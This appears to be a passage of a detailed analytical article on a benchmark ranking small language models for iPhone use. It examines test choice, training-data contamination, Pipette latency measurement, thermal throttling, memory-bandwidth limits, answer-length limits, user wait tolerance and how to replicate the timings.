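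A phone assistant should lose some points for guessing, but this penalty is large enough to decide which model ranks first. Adding easy questions would make the measure fairer, because a model that also declined to answer them would lose accuracy.

### Whether the tests represent phone use

Artificial Analysis describes the five tests as representing real-world mobile device usage, but cites no data on what people ask models on their phones. BFCL has the clearest connection to phone use, since an assistant has to call tools to set alarms and send messages. Following instructions matters for almost any request, although Pyatkin and colleagues concede that some of their constraints may seem contrived.

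The case for GPQA Diamond and MATH-500 is weaker. A student might well want help with a mathematics problem, but few people need to do graduate-level chemistry offline on a phone. The tests' answers are easy to check, and the questions require multi-step reasoning, which could also help with everyday planning. But the benchmark doesn't show that models with high scores are better at tasks such as rearranging a calendar. Together, the two tests make up 40% of the average and account for about 33 of Nanbeige4.2-3B's 63 points.

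MATH-500, IFBench and GPQA Diamond all used to be part of the main index for larger models. Artificial Analysis removed MATH-500 in August 2025, IFBench in June 2026 and GPQA Diamond in September 2026, a month after the phone ranking came out. A test that is too easy for the largest models can still separate small ones, as GPQA Diamond does. That makes it convenient to use, but doesn't mean it represents typical phone use.

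The five tests leave out several common uses. None measures the quality of a summary or a rewritten message. IFBench may include some of these tasks, but a summary with wrong facts can still pass if it has the right format. None of the tests uses images or speech, even though some phone-sized models accept both. The phone average also has no multilingual component, although Artificial Analysis has a separate index for larger models that covers 16 languages. The AA-Omniscience questions are all in English, and many of their sources come from the United States, Britain and other English-speaking countries.

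A model could therefore rank high and still write poor summaries or struggle in Spanish. Artificial Analysis plans to look into tests designed for small models and on-device use.

### Whether the models have seen the questions

Four of the five tests are public, and they make up 80% of the average. If their questions and answers were in a model's training data, the model could recall answers instead of working them out.

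Wu and colleagues found strong signs of this with MATH-500. They gave models the first 60% of each problem and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the correct answer to 53.6% of the incomplete problems. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On problems from a newer test, released after the Qwen model, Qwen's figures fell to zero and 2.0%.

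The finding shows that MATH-500 was circulating in training data by 2025, and later developers may have used similar data. A score of 96% is therefore weaker evidence of mathematical ability than the same score on new problems would be. The models in that experiment are older than the ones in the phone ranking, so it doesn't show that Nanbeige4.2-3B or Qwen3.5 9B memorized anything. Repeating the experiment on the current models would test that directly.

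AA-Omniscience is better protected against models training on its questions. Jackson and colleagues published only 600 of the 6,000, chosen so that models scored about the same on them as on the full set. A model that now scores much higher on the public questions may have trained on them. Artificial Analysis removed those 600 from the revised version in its main index, but the phone set still uses all 6,000 original questions.

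IFBench is harder to memorize because most of its prompts have no single correct answer, but a developer can still train on the same types of constraint.

### Why Pipette's average is different

The average on Liquid AI's Pipette dashboard gives equal weight to IFBench, GPQA Diamond, MATH-500 and IFStruct, which replaces BFCL and AA-Omniscience. Liquid AI's *IFStruct* has 2,000 prompts that ask for data in JSON or YAML, two text formats that programs can read. A program checks each reply for the required fields, the right types of value and the right number of items, and a single error fails the reply. The test is useful to developers whose apps process a model's output, but it doesn't measure whether a model calls functions when it should.

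This average leaves out AA-Omniscience, so LFM2.5-2.6B gets no credit for declining to guess. Science and mathematics make up half of the total instead of two-fifths.

The context limit is 32,768 tokens, twice the limit used for the main Artificial Analysis scores, so models that reason at length have more room to finish. Liquid AI also uses a temperature of 0.6 for every model and leaves the average blank if any of the four scores is missing.

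Even the shared tests are not identical. Liquid AI uses 300 IFBench prompts, while Artificial Analysis uses 294. Liquid AI's *MATH-500* uses only a program to check answers, with no language model for unclear cases. If the extracted answer doesn't match, the program checks the whole reply and then each of its last 150 lines, so a model could get credit for a correct result that it didn't present as its final answer. GPQA Diamond is the closest match. According to Liquid AI's *GPQA Diamond*, the company uses the same 198 questions, five attempts at each and Artificial Analysis' pattern for finding the answer.

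Liquid AI created IFStruct, runs all four tests and has its own models in the results. To limit bias in scoring individual answers, it hides the model's name from the scoring program, which receives only the reply's text and a few details of how it was generated. However, Liquid AI still decides which tests count.

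## Timing the models on the iPhone

At launch, the iPhone 17 Pro took 0.9 seconds to complete the standard request with LFM2.5-230M, the fastest model, and 26.7 seconds with Falcon-H1R-7B, the slowest. Smaller models are generally faster, but Falcon-H1R-7B was slower than both 9B models, and Nanbeige4.2-3B took 2.7 times as long as LFM2.5-2.6B, although their names suggest similar sizes.

### How Pipette times a request

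Every model reads and writes the same number of tokens. Models split text differently, so Pipette makes a separate prompt for each one, adding text until the model's own tokenizer counts exactly 1,024 tokens. It then prevents the model from ending its answer before 256 tokens. According to Liquid AI's *End-to-End Latency*, a wrong token count in the prompt or the answer invalidates the run. The model always picks its most probable next token, so random sampling doesn't affect the result.

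Counting in tokens slightly disadvantages models whose tokens cover more text, because they would need fewer tokens for the same email and would finish it sooner than the benchmark suggests.

Pipette's app runs the model in llama.cpp on the phone's graphics processor, through Metal. The clock starts when the app submits the prompt and stops at the last token of the answer. The measured time covers splitting the text into tokens, prefill and decode. It leaves out a warm-up run, which Liquid AI discards, and loading the model, which someone who has just opened an app would also have to wait for.

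The app then runs five timed repetitions. Before each one, it waits until the phone is cool and idle. iOS must report a normal thermal state, the chip must be below 36 °C, and other work must occupy less than one core of the main processor. If the phone doesn't meet all three conditions within five minutes, Pipette abandons the whole measurement and records an error. Liquid AI says that heavier models are more likely to fail this way because they heat the phone more. A missing time can therefore mean that the model didn't fit or that the phone stayed too warm.

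The published time is the mean of the five repetitions. Pipette also reports their sample standard deviation, which measures how much they differ:

Standard deviation = √(sum of squared differences from the mean ÷ (repetitions − 1))

If the repetitions take 7.9, 8.0, 8.0, 8.1 and 9.0 seconds, the mean is 8.2 seconds and the standard deviation is 0.45 seconds, or 5.5% of the mean. Liquid AI treats anything above 5% as a sign of a noisy or unstable run. The one slow repetition raises the mean by 0.2 seconds, but you can't tell this from the mean alone. The launch article quotes times without standard deviations, so a reader would need to look them up in Pipette's records to judge a small difference between two models.

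A low standard deviation doesn't rule out throttling. The check controls the phone's temperature only at the start of each repetition, so if the phone heats up and slows down the same way each time, the five results will still agree. Liquid AI acknowledges that long tests can include throttled time even with active cooling. On the Galaxy S26 Ultra, the hottest part of the main processor reaches its 105 °C limit within two to four seconds under full load. The iPhone has a different chip, and the tests run mostly on its graphics processor, so it may not heat up as quickly. But a 26-second repetition gives the phone much more time to overheat than a 0.9-second one, so throttling could make the slowest models look somewhat worse than they are.

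The standard deviation also describes only one run on one phone. It can't show how much another iPhone 17 Pro would differ.

### The conditions in the laboratory

The phone stays on a charger during the tests, with a powered cooler clamped to its back. Liquid AI keeps coolers off the screen because they can cause phantom touches, and it puts the phone's settings into a fixed state before testing. Its energy measurements showed that the iPhone still drew on its battery during a repetition while plugged in.

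These conditions make models easier to compare, but Liquid AI says that a device with added cooling doesn't represent the product as sold. *LLM Inference at the Edge* (2026) reports that an iPhone 16 Pro without a cooler slowed to 41.5% below its peak speed under continuous use.

Reading the chip's temperature requires private Apple interfaces. The public ones report only a broad thermal state, which can stay normal after the chip starts to slow down. Apple doesn't allow apps in the App Store to use the private interfaces, so the App Store version of Pipette estimates the temperature from the motion sensors and accepts anything below 38 °C. Liquid AI's published results come from a version with the private interfaces turned on. Anyone can build it from the public code, but it runs only on iPhones registered for development.

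### What is known about the launch tests

The temperature limit and the description of the cooler come from documentation dated November 2026. By then, Liquid AI had changed its benchmark harness, the software that runs the tests, since the launch. Its *Replication Guide* lists results collected before 27 October under version 1.0 of the harness and later results under version 1.1. The guide covers only version 1.1, so it gives no procedure for reproducing the launch times.

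Liquid AI's August announcement confirms the main steps, including checking temperature and load before each repetition and using Metal. Artificial Analysis mentioned a climate-controlled test facility. Neither launch article gives the 36 °C limit or describes the cooler. Liquid AI's article refers readers to its page on device conditions for power and cooling, which suggests that some controls were already in place, but the November text doesn't show exactly what they were.

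The pre-launch copy of *End-to-End Latency* says that iPhone tests used a "device-side thermal cooldown" instead of the readiness check that other devices shared. This could be an earlier name for the app's current check, or a less strict procedure that the current check has since replaced.

The runtime can also change between results. Liquid AI now uses build b11988 of llama.cpp for most models, and its dashboard can combine results from several versions of the Pipette app. If the records for a launch time and a newer one list different software versions, a faster time may be due to better software rather than a faster model.

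### How the time divides between reading and writing

Writing takes up about 18.3 of Nanbeige4.2-3B's 21.4 seconds. Most of the other 3.1 seconds presumably goes to reading the prompt, at roughly 330 tokens per second. The published writing speed of 14 tokens per second is rounded, so the remaining time could be from 2.4 to 3.7 seconds.

The writing speed also comes from a separate test. In the procedure described in Liquid AI's *Decode Throughput*, the app fills the context to a chosen length and then times the next 100 tokens. Speed depends on that length, so dividing the standard request in this way gives only an estimate.

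Pipette's dashboard labels its prefill time column TTFT, short for "time to first token". The label is misleading because, as Liquid AI's *Prefill Throughput* explains, the figure leaves out the time spent splitting the text into tokens and delivering the first token of the answer. A user would wait a little longer than the listed time before seeing a reply begin.

A longer prompt may add less time than expected, because generating the answer takes most of the time. MiniCPM5-1B finished the standard request in 2.9 seconds at launch. With a prompt twice as long (2,048 tokens) and an answer of the same length, Liquid AI measured 3.47 seconds, about a fifth more.

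Longer prompts can also slow down the writing, much more for some models than for others. Liquid AI tested two 350-million-weight versions of IBM's Granite 4.0 on the Galaxy S26 Ultra. When the prompt grew from 256 to 4,096 tokens, Granite-4.0-H-350M kept 78.4% of its writing speed, while Granite-4.0-350M kept only 33.8%. So the ranking by time at 1,024 tokens may not hold for an app that summarizes long documents.

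### How memory bandwidth limits writing speed

Even without a phone, it is possible to estimate the fastest speed at which a model could write. For each new token, the processor has to fetch all the weights it needs from memory, but it does little arithmetic with each one. It therefore spends most of its time waiting for data. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) gives the resulting limit, which for a model that uses only some of its weights becomes:

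Decode ceiling in tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ bytes of weights read per token

Memory bandwidth is how much data the memory can deliver each second. Notebookcheck lists up to 75.8 GB per second for the iPhone 17 Pro. Calculating it from the memory's specifications gives 76.8 GB per second, but the difference of about 1% doesn't matter here.

Prefill speed depends mainly on how fast the processor can calculate, because it can fetch a weight once and use it for many prompt tokens. *BaseRT* (2026) reports this pattern on the M5 Pro, an Apple chip for computers. Three runtimes came close to the bandwidth limit when writing output with larger models. The chip's new matrix units sped up prefill but did not raise the limit on writing speed.

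The table applies the formula to five of the launch models at 4.9 bits per weight. The measured times include reading the prompt, so they should be longer than the minimum writing times.

| Model | Weights read per token | Data read per token | Ceiling, tokens per second | Minimum time to write 256 tokens | Measured time for the whole request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5-230M | 0.23 billion | 0.14 GB | 540 | 0.5 s | 0.9 s |
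| LFM2.5-8B-A1B | 1.5 billion | 0.9 GB | 82 | 3.1 s | 5.7 s |
| LFM2.5-2.6B | 2.7 billion | 1.7 GB | 45 | 5.7 s | 8.0 s |
| Nanbeige4.2-3B, if it reads its weights once | 3–4 billion | 1.8–2.5 GB | 31–41 | 6.2–8.3 s | 21.4 s |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 9 billion | 5.5 GB | 14 | 18.6 s | over 25 s |

Qwen3.5 9B fits the formula well. It can write at most 14 tokens per second, so its answer takes at least 18.6 seconds. Reading the prompt and ordinary inefficiency could plausibly account for the rest of its time. Faster software could reduce that remainder, but a 9B model at this precision can't write the answer in less than 18.6 seconds on this phone as long as it fetches all its weights for every token.

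If LFM2.5-8B-A1B, the mixture-of-experts model, had to read all of its 8.5 billion weights for each token, writing the answer would take at least 17.6 seconds. The phone finished the whole request in 5.7 seconds, so the model must read only a fraction of them per token. The request still took 1.8 times the minimum writing time based on that fraction, compared with 1.4 times the minimum for LFM2.5-2.6B. Prefill may explain the difference, because the 1,024 prompt tokens don't all use the same weights and together probably require most of the model.

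Actual speeds should be below the ceiling, because it ignores the KV cache, which the phone also has to read for each token, and assumes that the memory always delivers its maximum bandwidth. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) reports that, with models of 7 to 8 billion weights, Nvidia's L4, a data-centre chip with 300 GB per second, used about 81% of its bandwidth, while the H100, with 3,350 GB per second, used only 27%. A phone's memory is much slower than either chip's, so the share of bandwidth it uses is more likely to resemble the L4's.

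Phone measurements also suggest some loss. *Is Your NPU Ready for LLMs?* (2026) measured 57 to 60 GB per second for the main and graphics processors of a Xiaomi 15. If the iPhone reached only 60 GB per second, all the ceilings in the table would fall by about a fifth, and the measured times would still be possible.

### Why Nanbeige4.2-3B is so slow

Nanbeige4.2-3B is the exception in the table. It writes 14 tokens per second, less than half the maximum the formula gives for a model that reads three or four billion weights once per token.

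The design of Nanbeige4.2-3B explains most of the difference. *Nanbeige4.2-3B* (Nanbeige LLM Lab, 2026) describes the model as a looped transformer, in which each token passes through all the layers twice before the model generates the next token. The second pass makes the model more capable without adding weights, but the phone has to do as much computation as it would for a deeper model.

The model also has to fetch its weights twice. One pass uses about 1.8 GB of weights, but the fast cache on the iPhone's chip holds only 32 MB, so almost nothing from the first pass is still there when the second begins. Two passes through three billion weights therefore mean fetching six billion. The tables that convert tokens into numbers and back hold roughly another billion, and the model needs some or all of these to choose each token.

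The phone therefore reads 3.7 to 4.3 GB per token when running Nanbeige4.2-3B, which limits the model to between 18 and 21 tokens per second. Its measured speed of 14 tokens per second is 68% to 79% of that limit. LFM2.5-2.6B finishes in 8.0 seconds, so it must write at least 32 tokens per second, or 71% of its limit. The two models therefore seem to use the phone's memory bandwidth about equally well. Nanbeige4.2-3B reads 2.2 to 2.6 times as much data per token as LFM2.5-2.6B and takes 2.7 times as long.

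This is a calculation, not a measurement of the phone's memory activity, and software may account for some of the remaining gap. Nanbeige's model card directs llama.cpp users to the developer's modified copy, which suggests that support for the design was still new. Halloran (2026), in *Nanbeige4.2-3B on Apple Silicon*, independently describes the same trade-off after running the model on a Mac with different software. The loop allows the model to have fewer weights but requires more computation and memory.

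The developers accepted the extra work deliberately. In *Undocumented config params + two questions on loop depth and length-control RL*, they told a user that three passes had done better than two in small experiments, but not by enough to justify the additional computation.

The loop also helps explain the model's 4.0 GB peak memory, because each pass has its own KV cache. Nanbeige LLM Lab tried sharing one cache between the passes, which halved the cache's size, but the model performed worse. The model also has about four billion weights in total, so it needs more space than its name suggests. Nanbeige4.2-3B is about as large a download as a 3B or 4B model, but it writes about as slowly as a model twice that size.

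### Liquid AI's interest in the results

Liquid AI runs the timings and also competes in the ranking. At launch, six models were on the Pareto frontier for speed and quality, meaning that no other model was better on one measure and at least as good on the other. Three of them were Liquid AI's: LFM2.5-230M, LFM2.5-8B-A1B and LFM2.5-2.6B.

A company in this position could favour its own models without inventing numbers, for instance by choosing runtime settings that suit them or repeating a test after a disappointing result. There is no evidence that Liquid AI did either, but readers should know how much of the ranking depends on its work.

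The conflict of interest hardly matters for the joint leaders. Small adjustments to the settings could not plausibly produce the gap between 8.0 and 21.4 seconds, and Nanbeige4.2-3B's design accounts for most of it. The bandwidth calculation also provides a rough check on Liquid AI's models. They took 1.4 to 1.9 times their minimum writing times, so none is implausibly fast, but this check would not catch a bias of about 10%.

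A much smaller bias could affect LFM2.5-8B-A1B's place on the frontier. It scored 58 and Ling 3.0 Tiny, a competitor's model, scored 59, and both took 5.7 seconds. LFM2.5-8B-A1B can therefore be on the frontier only if it was faster before rounding, by less than 0.1 seconds. That difference is under 2% of the time, well within the variation that Liquid AI accepts between repetitions, so the two models are better treated as equally fast.

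The most effective safeguard is the separate scoring, in which Liquid AI had no part. The speed comparison still depends entirely on Liquid AI's measurements.

Liquid AI has also published Pipette's code under a licence that lets others use and change it. Outsiders can check the code for settings that favour particular models and run the tests on their own phones. But they can't tell from the code how Liquid AI prepared its phone, and the launch results are harder to reproduce than the current ones because there are no instructions for version 1.0.

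The dashboard normally shows the latest eligible run, so a company could in principle repeat a test until it liked the result. Someone who suspected this could look for repeated submissions in the raw records. According to Liquid AI, these include the measured value, the settings, the software version and the time of submission, as well as the standard deviation where the test reports one. But they don't always include the power conditions, and they don't include the cooling, so a reader can't use them to confirm that a rival's model had the same cooler as one of Liquid AI's.

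Artificial Analysis says it independently validated Liquid AI's methodology, including the test software and the climate-controlled facility. This outside scrutiny is useful, but it does not confirm the results, and the launch article contains no timings that Artificial Analysis made itself. Liquid AI calls the published results "verified", although they all come from its own devices. Readers would have a direct check on the figures if Artificial Analysis timed even a few models on its own iPhone 17 Pro, including two or three from Liquid AI's competitors.

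## Limiting the length and time of an answer

LFM2.5-2.6B and Nanbeige4.2-3B share first place with a score of 63 when the prompt and answer together can take up to 16K tokens. When an answer can be only as long as the model can write in one minute on the iPhone 17 Pro, LFM2.5-2.6B drops to 38 and Nanbeige4.2-3B to 18, because many of their answers no longer fit.

### How the limits work

At launch, Artificial Analysis published scores under three limits. The main one is a context limit of 16K tokens, which has to hold the prompt, any reasoning and the final answer. Some models stop earlier because they have a lower output limit of their own. In tasks with several turns, Artificial Analysis doesn't trim or summarize the earlier conversation to make room. Another set of scores uses a 64K context limit.

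The one-minute scores limit the answer according to the phone's speed:

Maximum answer in tokens = writing speed in tokens per second × 60

Nanbeige4.2-3B writes 14 tokens per second (rounded), so it can write about 850 tokens in a minute. A model that writes 55 tokens per second can write 3,300 in the same time.

The formula leaves out the time the phone needs to read the prompt. This matters little for a short prompt. Nanbeige4.2-3B reads 1,024 tokens in about three seconds, enough time to write about 40 of its 850 tokens. But at the same reading speed, a 4,000-token prompt would take 12 seconds, a fifth of the minute.

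Only the one-minute score depends on the phone. The answers come from the separate quality tests, but the writing speed that Liquid AI measured limits their length. A faster phone could raise LFM2.5-2.6B's one-minute score of 38. A build that failed on the iPhone has no writing speed there, so it can't have a one-minute score.

An answer that stops before its conclusion counts as wrong, however good the reasoning was. On the tests with five attempts at each question, the model loses only that attempt. On AA-Omniscience, wrong answers also lower the non-hallucination score, so the rule, taken literally, penalizes a model that ran out of room as if it had invented a fact, although the user would see no answer rather than a false one.

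*Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) records the length of each response and whether it was right, wrong or incomplete, so that one can estimate the probability of each outcome at a given token limit. Readers could use such scores to tell whether a model lacks the ability to answer correctly or only needs more time.

### The three rankings

The launch summary gives the following scores. A dash means that it leaves the score out.

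| Model | 16K tokens | 64K tokens | One minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanbeige4.2-3B | 63 | 65 | 18 |
| LFM2.5-2.6B | 63 | 64 | 38 |
| Ornith-1.0-9B | 62 | – | – |
| Qwen3.5 9B (Reasoning) | 61 | 64 | 14 |
| Ling 3.0 Tiny | 59 | 66 | – |
| LFM2.5-8B-A1B | 58 | – | 47 |
| LFM2-2.6B-Exp | – | – | 45 |
| Gemma 4 E4B (Non-reasoning) | – | – | 44 |

Ling 3.0 Tiny gains seven points when the length limit is raised to 64K, which puts it in first place. Its one-point lead over Nanbeige4.2-3B is too small to mean much, given the uncertainty in the tests. The gaps are much larger with a one-minute time limit, under which LFM2.5-8B-A1B leads Nanbeige4.2-3B by 29 points.

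LFM2.5-2.6B, Nanbeige4.2-3B and Qwen3.5 9B (Reasoning) keep their order relative to one another under the one-minute limit, so Artificial Analysis exaggerates when it says the limit inverts the order completely. But the gap between the best and worst of these three grows from two points to 24, and three models from outside the top four overtake them all.

The scores of 18 and 14 that the two models get in a minute are also lower than the nearly 22 points that a model could get by declining every request and guessing at random on GPQA Diamond.

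### Why long answers reverse the order

Qwen3.5 9B wrote 74.5 million tokens in one pass through the five tests, while Gemma 4 E4B (Reasoning) wrote 5.2 million and scored within two points of Qwen. One pass covers 7,632 questions and tasks, so Qwen averaged about 9,800 tokens on each and Gemma about 680. Both models were in reasoning mode, so reasoning doesn't have to take thousands of tokens per question.

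Qwen3.5 9B probably used much of its output trying to recall facts, because 6,000 of the questions come from AA-Omniscience. If its total output comes from the 16K runs, the other 1,632 tasks could have used at most about 27 million tokens, which leaves an average of at least about 8,000 tokens for each factual question. Long reasoning can do little to help a model answer such a question if it never learned the fact.

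Qwen3.5 9B (Reasoning) reached the 16K limit in 29% of its generations. Quadrupling the limit raised its score by only three points, so many of those answers probably stayed wrong or unfinished.

The one-minute limit is far tighter. Memory bandwidth limits Qwen3.5 9B to about 14 tokens per second on the iPhone, so it can write at most 840 tokens in that time. LFM2.5-2.6B's total time and bandwidth limit imply a speed of 32 to 45 tokens per second, or roughly 1,900 to 2,700 tokens in a minute. LFM2.5-8B-A1B, the faster mixture-of-experts model, can write at least 2,700. Gemma 4 E4B does well because it ran without its reasoning mode, rather than because of its speed.

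A reasoning model can lose nearly all the benefit of its reasoning if it stops slightly too early. *Budget, Readout or Reasoning?* (2026) shows this with small models that had to choose the most profitable bid from a menu. With seven options, several Qwen models and DeepSeek-8B needed 544 to 840 tokens before half of their responses had worked through every option. Responses that had done so chose correctly in 84% to 89% of cases. Asking for a list in the prompt lowered Qwen3-8B's result by 22 points because its lists became longer and no longer fitted within the limit.

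The same effect appears in mathematics. In *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025), Phi-4 scored 79% with about 380 tokens per answer. Its reasoning version, Phi-4-reasoning, scored 72% with about 6,070 tokens, and 53% when limited to 1,024 tokens.

*Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them* (Guedes de Souza and Panisson, 2026) uses two of the same tests as the phone benchmark and also counts unfinished answers as wrong. On MATH-500, LLaMA-3.3 70B led GPT-OSS 20B by 63% to 48% with a limit of 1,024 tokens. At 4,096 tokens, GPT-OSS 20B was nominally ahead, by 71% to 67%. Qwen-3 32B did badly under this rule, and on GPQA Diamond it left 60% of its answers unfinished even at 4,096 tokens. But it came first, with 87%, on the MATH-500 problems that all four models in the study completed. Guedes de Souza and Panisson consider both measures legitimate, because answering with enough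 tokens and answering within a limit are different abilities.

These models are mostly larger than the ones on the phone, so their scores don't predict how far a particular phone build's score would fall. The length of a model's answers gives a better indication. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) compares six models at limits from 1K tokens upwards and finds that those with concise reasoning tend to lose less accuracy as the limit tightens. Accuracy without a limit was less informative. Phone users can look for signs of long answers on the live results page, where Artificial Analysis charts how often each model reaches the 16K limit.

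### The wait behind a 16K answer

If the prompt is short, an answer can fill almost the whole context. The table shows how long such an answer takes at 55 tokens per second, Artificial Analysis's example speed for the iPhone 17 Pro, and at 14 tokens per second, the speed of Nanbeige4.2-3B.

| Tokens written | At 55 tokens per second | At 14 tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 5 seconds | 18 seconds |
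| 850 | 15 seconds | 1 minute |
| 4,096 | 1.2 minutes | 4.9 minutes |
| 16,384 | 5.0 minutes | 19.5 minutes |
| 65,536 | 20 minutes | 78 minutes |

Real waits would probably be longer, because models generate text more slowly as the context grows and as the phone heats up. The slowdown varies a lot between models, as Liquid AI found with the two small Granite models.

The end-to-end generation time does not reflect these waits because it covers a fixed 256 output tokens. Qwen3.5 9B's average answer in the quality tests is about 38 times that length. The model takes a little over 25 seconds for the standard request, but would take more than 11 minutes for an answer of average length.

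This affects how to read the main chart, which plots average score against end-to-end generation time. The chart shows Nanbeige4.2-3B at 63 points and 21.4 seconds, but the model does not reach that score in that time. In 21.4 seconds it reads the prompt and writes 256 tokens. It scores 18 with 850 tokens per answer, so it would presumably score no higher with 256. The score of 63 comes from answers that can take many minutes on the phone.

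The mismatch is smaller for models that give short answers, so the chart makes models that give long answers look better than they are. Gemma 4 E4B (Reasoning), for example, averages 680 tokens per answer, less than three times the length that Liquid AI timed.

### Whether a phone has room for 16K

Artificial Analysis calls its main limit "lenient", because phones often allow fewer than 4K tokens in practice. For example, the model built into the iPhone's software has a context of 4,096 tokens per session, according to Apple's *Managing the on-device foundation model's context window*. Instructions, questions, tool descriptions, tool results and all replies have to share it. In English a token is roughly three to four characters, so a session can hold about 12,000 to 16,000 characters. An app that exceeds the limit gets an error and has to start a new session.

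In the Apple developer forum thread *On-device model capabilities, limits, and versioning*, an Apple engineer repeated the 4K figure for the 2026 models. An app built on Apple's own phone model therefore couldn't give a 16K answer. For longer work, Apple offers developers a much larger model with a 32,000-token context and a reasoning mode, but that model runs on Apple's servers.

Other apps can supply their own model and set their own limit, as the benchmark does with llama.cpp. Memory is the constraint for these apps, but the benchmark's entry rule allows for a KV cache of only 8K tokens, half the 16K context used in scoring. The standard tests from Liquid AI use prompts of up to 8,192 tokens, so they don't establish whether these models could hold a 16K context on the phone.

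This is probably not a problem for small models, but it could be for Ornith-1.0-9B and Qwen3.5 9B, which already use 6.9 GB at 4K and would need a larger cache at 16K. Their scores of 62 and 61 may partly reflect answers that would not fit in an app's memory.

Artificial Analysis's claim that a 64K context does not fit in a phone's memory is too sweeping. LFM2.5-2.6B needs about 16 KB of cache per token, or 1.07 GB for 64K. Adding the extra cache to its measured peak of 2.3 GB gives about 3.3 GB, less than Nanbeige4.2-3B uses at 4K. This estimate leaves out any other memory that grows with the context, but a 12 GB phone leaves plenty of room for error. The claim is more reasonable for models with attention in every layer, since a 30-layer model of that kind would need 4 GB for the cache alone.

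Time is a stronger objection to 64K. Even LFM2.5-2.6B would need at least 24 minutes to write that much.

### How long people will wait

Research on chatbots gives some idea of how patient users are, although none of the studies below involved a model running on a phone.

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Worth the Wait?*, examined 324,029 conversations on compar:IA, a French government website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models. About 23% of visitors asked a second question. Chen and colleagues divided the conversations into ten groups by how slow the answers were for their length and model, and adjusted for differences such as topic and time of day. In the fastest eight groups, whose median waits ranged from 10 to 40 seconds, the share asking a second question hardly varied. It was 0.9 percentage points lower in the group with a median wait of 55 seconds, and 3.6 percentage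 points lower in the slowest group, at 111 seconds.

So people on this site began to give up at around one minute, but most of those who would have continued after a quick answer still did so after nearly two. They could also read the text as it appeared, which is easier to bear than waiting at a blank screen. The results can't show how many people would wait the five to 20 minutes that a full 16K context can take.

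Ordinary chatbot users are used to much shorter waits. Chen and colleagues also analysed 4.4 million ChatGPT replies from 2023 to 2025. The median reply took 6 seconds, and 95% took no more than 43 seconds.

However, a faster response can seem less thoughtful. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues, 2026), 240 people did writing and advice tasks with an assistant that paused for 2, 9 or 20 seconds before its first word. Those with the shortest pause rated the thoughtfulness of its answers at 5.76 out of 7, compared with 6.09 and 6.11 for the longer pauses. Some participants thought the assistant was deliberating during the pause. The length of the pause made no detectable difference to how many prompts people wrote.

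Users might therefore tolerate 20 seconds of hidden reasoning in a phone app. A model can generate only 280 tokens in that time at 14 tokens per second, or 1,100 at 55 tokens per second.

Spoken conversation leaves much less time. In *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025), 31 of 54 participants preferred the virtual characters that replied after 1.5 seconds, and 33 disliked those that took 6.5 seconds. A voice assistant that reasoned for a minute would be hard to use. But someone who leaves the phone to sort notes overnight may not mind if an answer takes 20 minutes, as long as the battery lasts.

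### Which limit should decide the main ranking

Artificial Analysis gives three reasons for using a 16K context instead of 64K: the larger context needs too much memory, the wait could exceed 20 minutes, and a long answer drains the battery. The objection about time also applies to a slow model at 16K, since Nanbeige4.2-3B needs about 20 minutes to fill that context.

Artificial Analysis also acknowledges that one minute may be closer to the longest wait that phone users will accept, but doesn't explain why that limit isn't the main one. The research above supports a one-minute limit over a 16K-token limit for someone waiting with the phone in hand. One minute is much stricter than Apple's 4K context for slow models but close to it for fast ones, since a phone that writes 55 tokens per second produces 3,300 tokens in a minute.

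There are still good reasons not to rank the models by their one-minute scores. These scores apply to one phone and one version of the runtime, and faster software would change them even if the models stayed the same. The eight builds that failed on the iPhone would drop out of the ranking. The quality scores would also depend directly on Liquid AI's timings, and Liquid AI made the top two models under this limit. Keeping 16K as the main limit keeps the scores independent of the company's measurements.

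The one-minute limit is also arbitrary, because a model that needs 61 seconds gets no credit for an answer that would have earned full credit at 59. *EdgeReasoning* (2025) found that different time limits can favour different models on small graphics processors made for use outside data centres. Only models with 1.5 billion weights could answer in under 5 seconds. Models with 8 billion weights and no reasoning mode were best between 15 and 30 seconds, and a reasoning model with 14 billion weights was best beyond 30 seconds.

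The scoring rule discards unfinished reasoning, but an app could also tell the model to answer with what it has, or pass the partial reasoning to another model. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) compares such methods. When reasoning was stopped at 1,500 tokens, a separate model called Jev gave answers that were on average 8.6 points more accurate than the original models' forced answers. A phone may not have enough memory for a second model, but forcing an answer doesn't require one. Nanbeige4.2-3B could therefore probably score higher than 18 in a well-designed app with the same one-minute limit.

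Reporting scores at several limits, as Guedes de Souza and Panisson recommend, would be more useful than choosing between 16K tokens and one minute. It might not require new tests, because an answer that finished after 3,000 tokens would exceed a 2,000-token limit but fit within a 4,000-token one. If Artificial Analysis published the length and result of every answer, readers could multiply their phone's writing speed by the time they are willing to wait and look up the score for that many tokens.

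## Repeating the test outside the laboratory

Readers need a writing speed for their own phone to look up how well a model does in the time they are willing to wait. Liquid AI's speeds come from a phone that starts each repetition cool and has a powered cooler on its back. Other people's tests suggest that an ordinary iPhone 17 Pro slows down noticeably within a minute of continuous writing, and that a different runtime can make it about 50% faster.

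### Repeating a measurement with Pipette

Anyone can time a model on their own iPhone with Pipette, without setting up a server. For results collected since 27 October 2026, the procedure in Liquid AI's documentation comes down to these steps:

1. Open the record of the published result on Pipette's website. Note the model file, quantization, llama.cpp version, runtime flags, iOS version and date.
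2. Download the same file at the same revision, because two files with the same format name can hold different weights.
3. Build the app from release 2026.11.1 of the source code with the setting `PIPETTE_PRIVATE_THERMAL=1`, and install it on an iPhone registered for development. Check that its llama.cpp version matches the record.
4. Choose the test with the same token counts, which appear in its name. The standard request is `end_to_end_latency_1024_256`. Writing speed after a prompt of the same length is `decode_throughput_1024_100`, and peak memory at 4K context is `max_memory_usage_4096`.
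5. Leave flash attention, a way of calculating attention that moves less data, at the app's default setting. Liquid AI does the same for its iPhone results.
6. Put the phone on a charger, close other apps and attach a cooler. Write down the cooling and the room temperature. Pipette can record the battery level, the charging state and whether power saving is on, but it has no field for cooling.
7. Run the test and compare both the mean and the standard deviation with the published ones.

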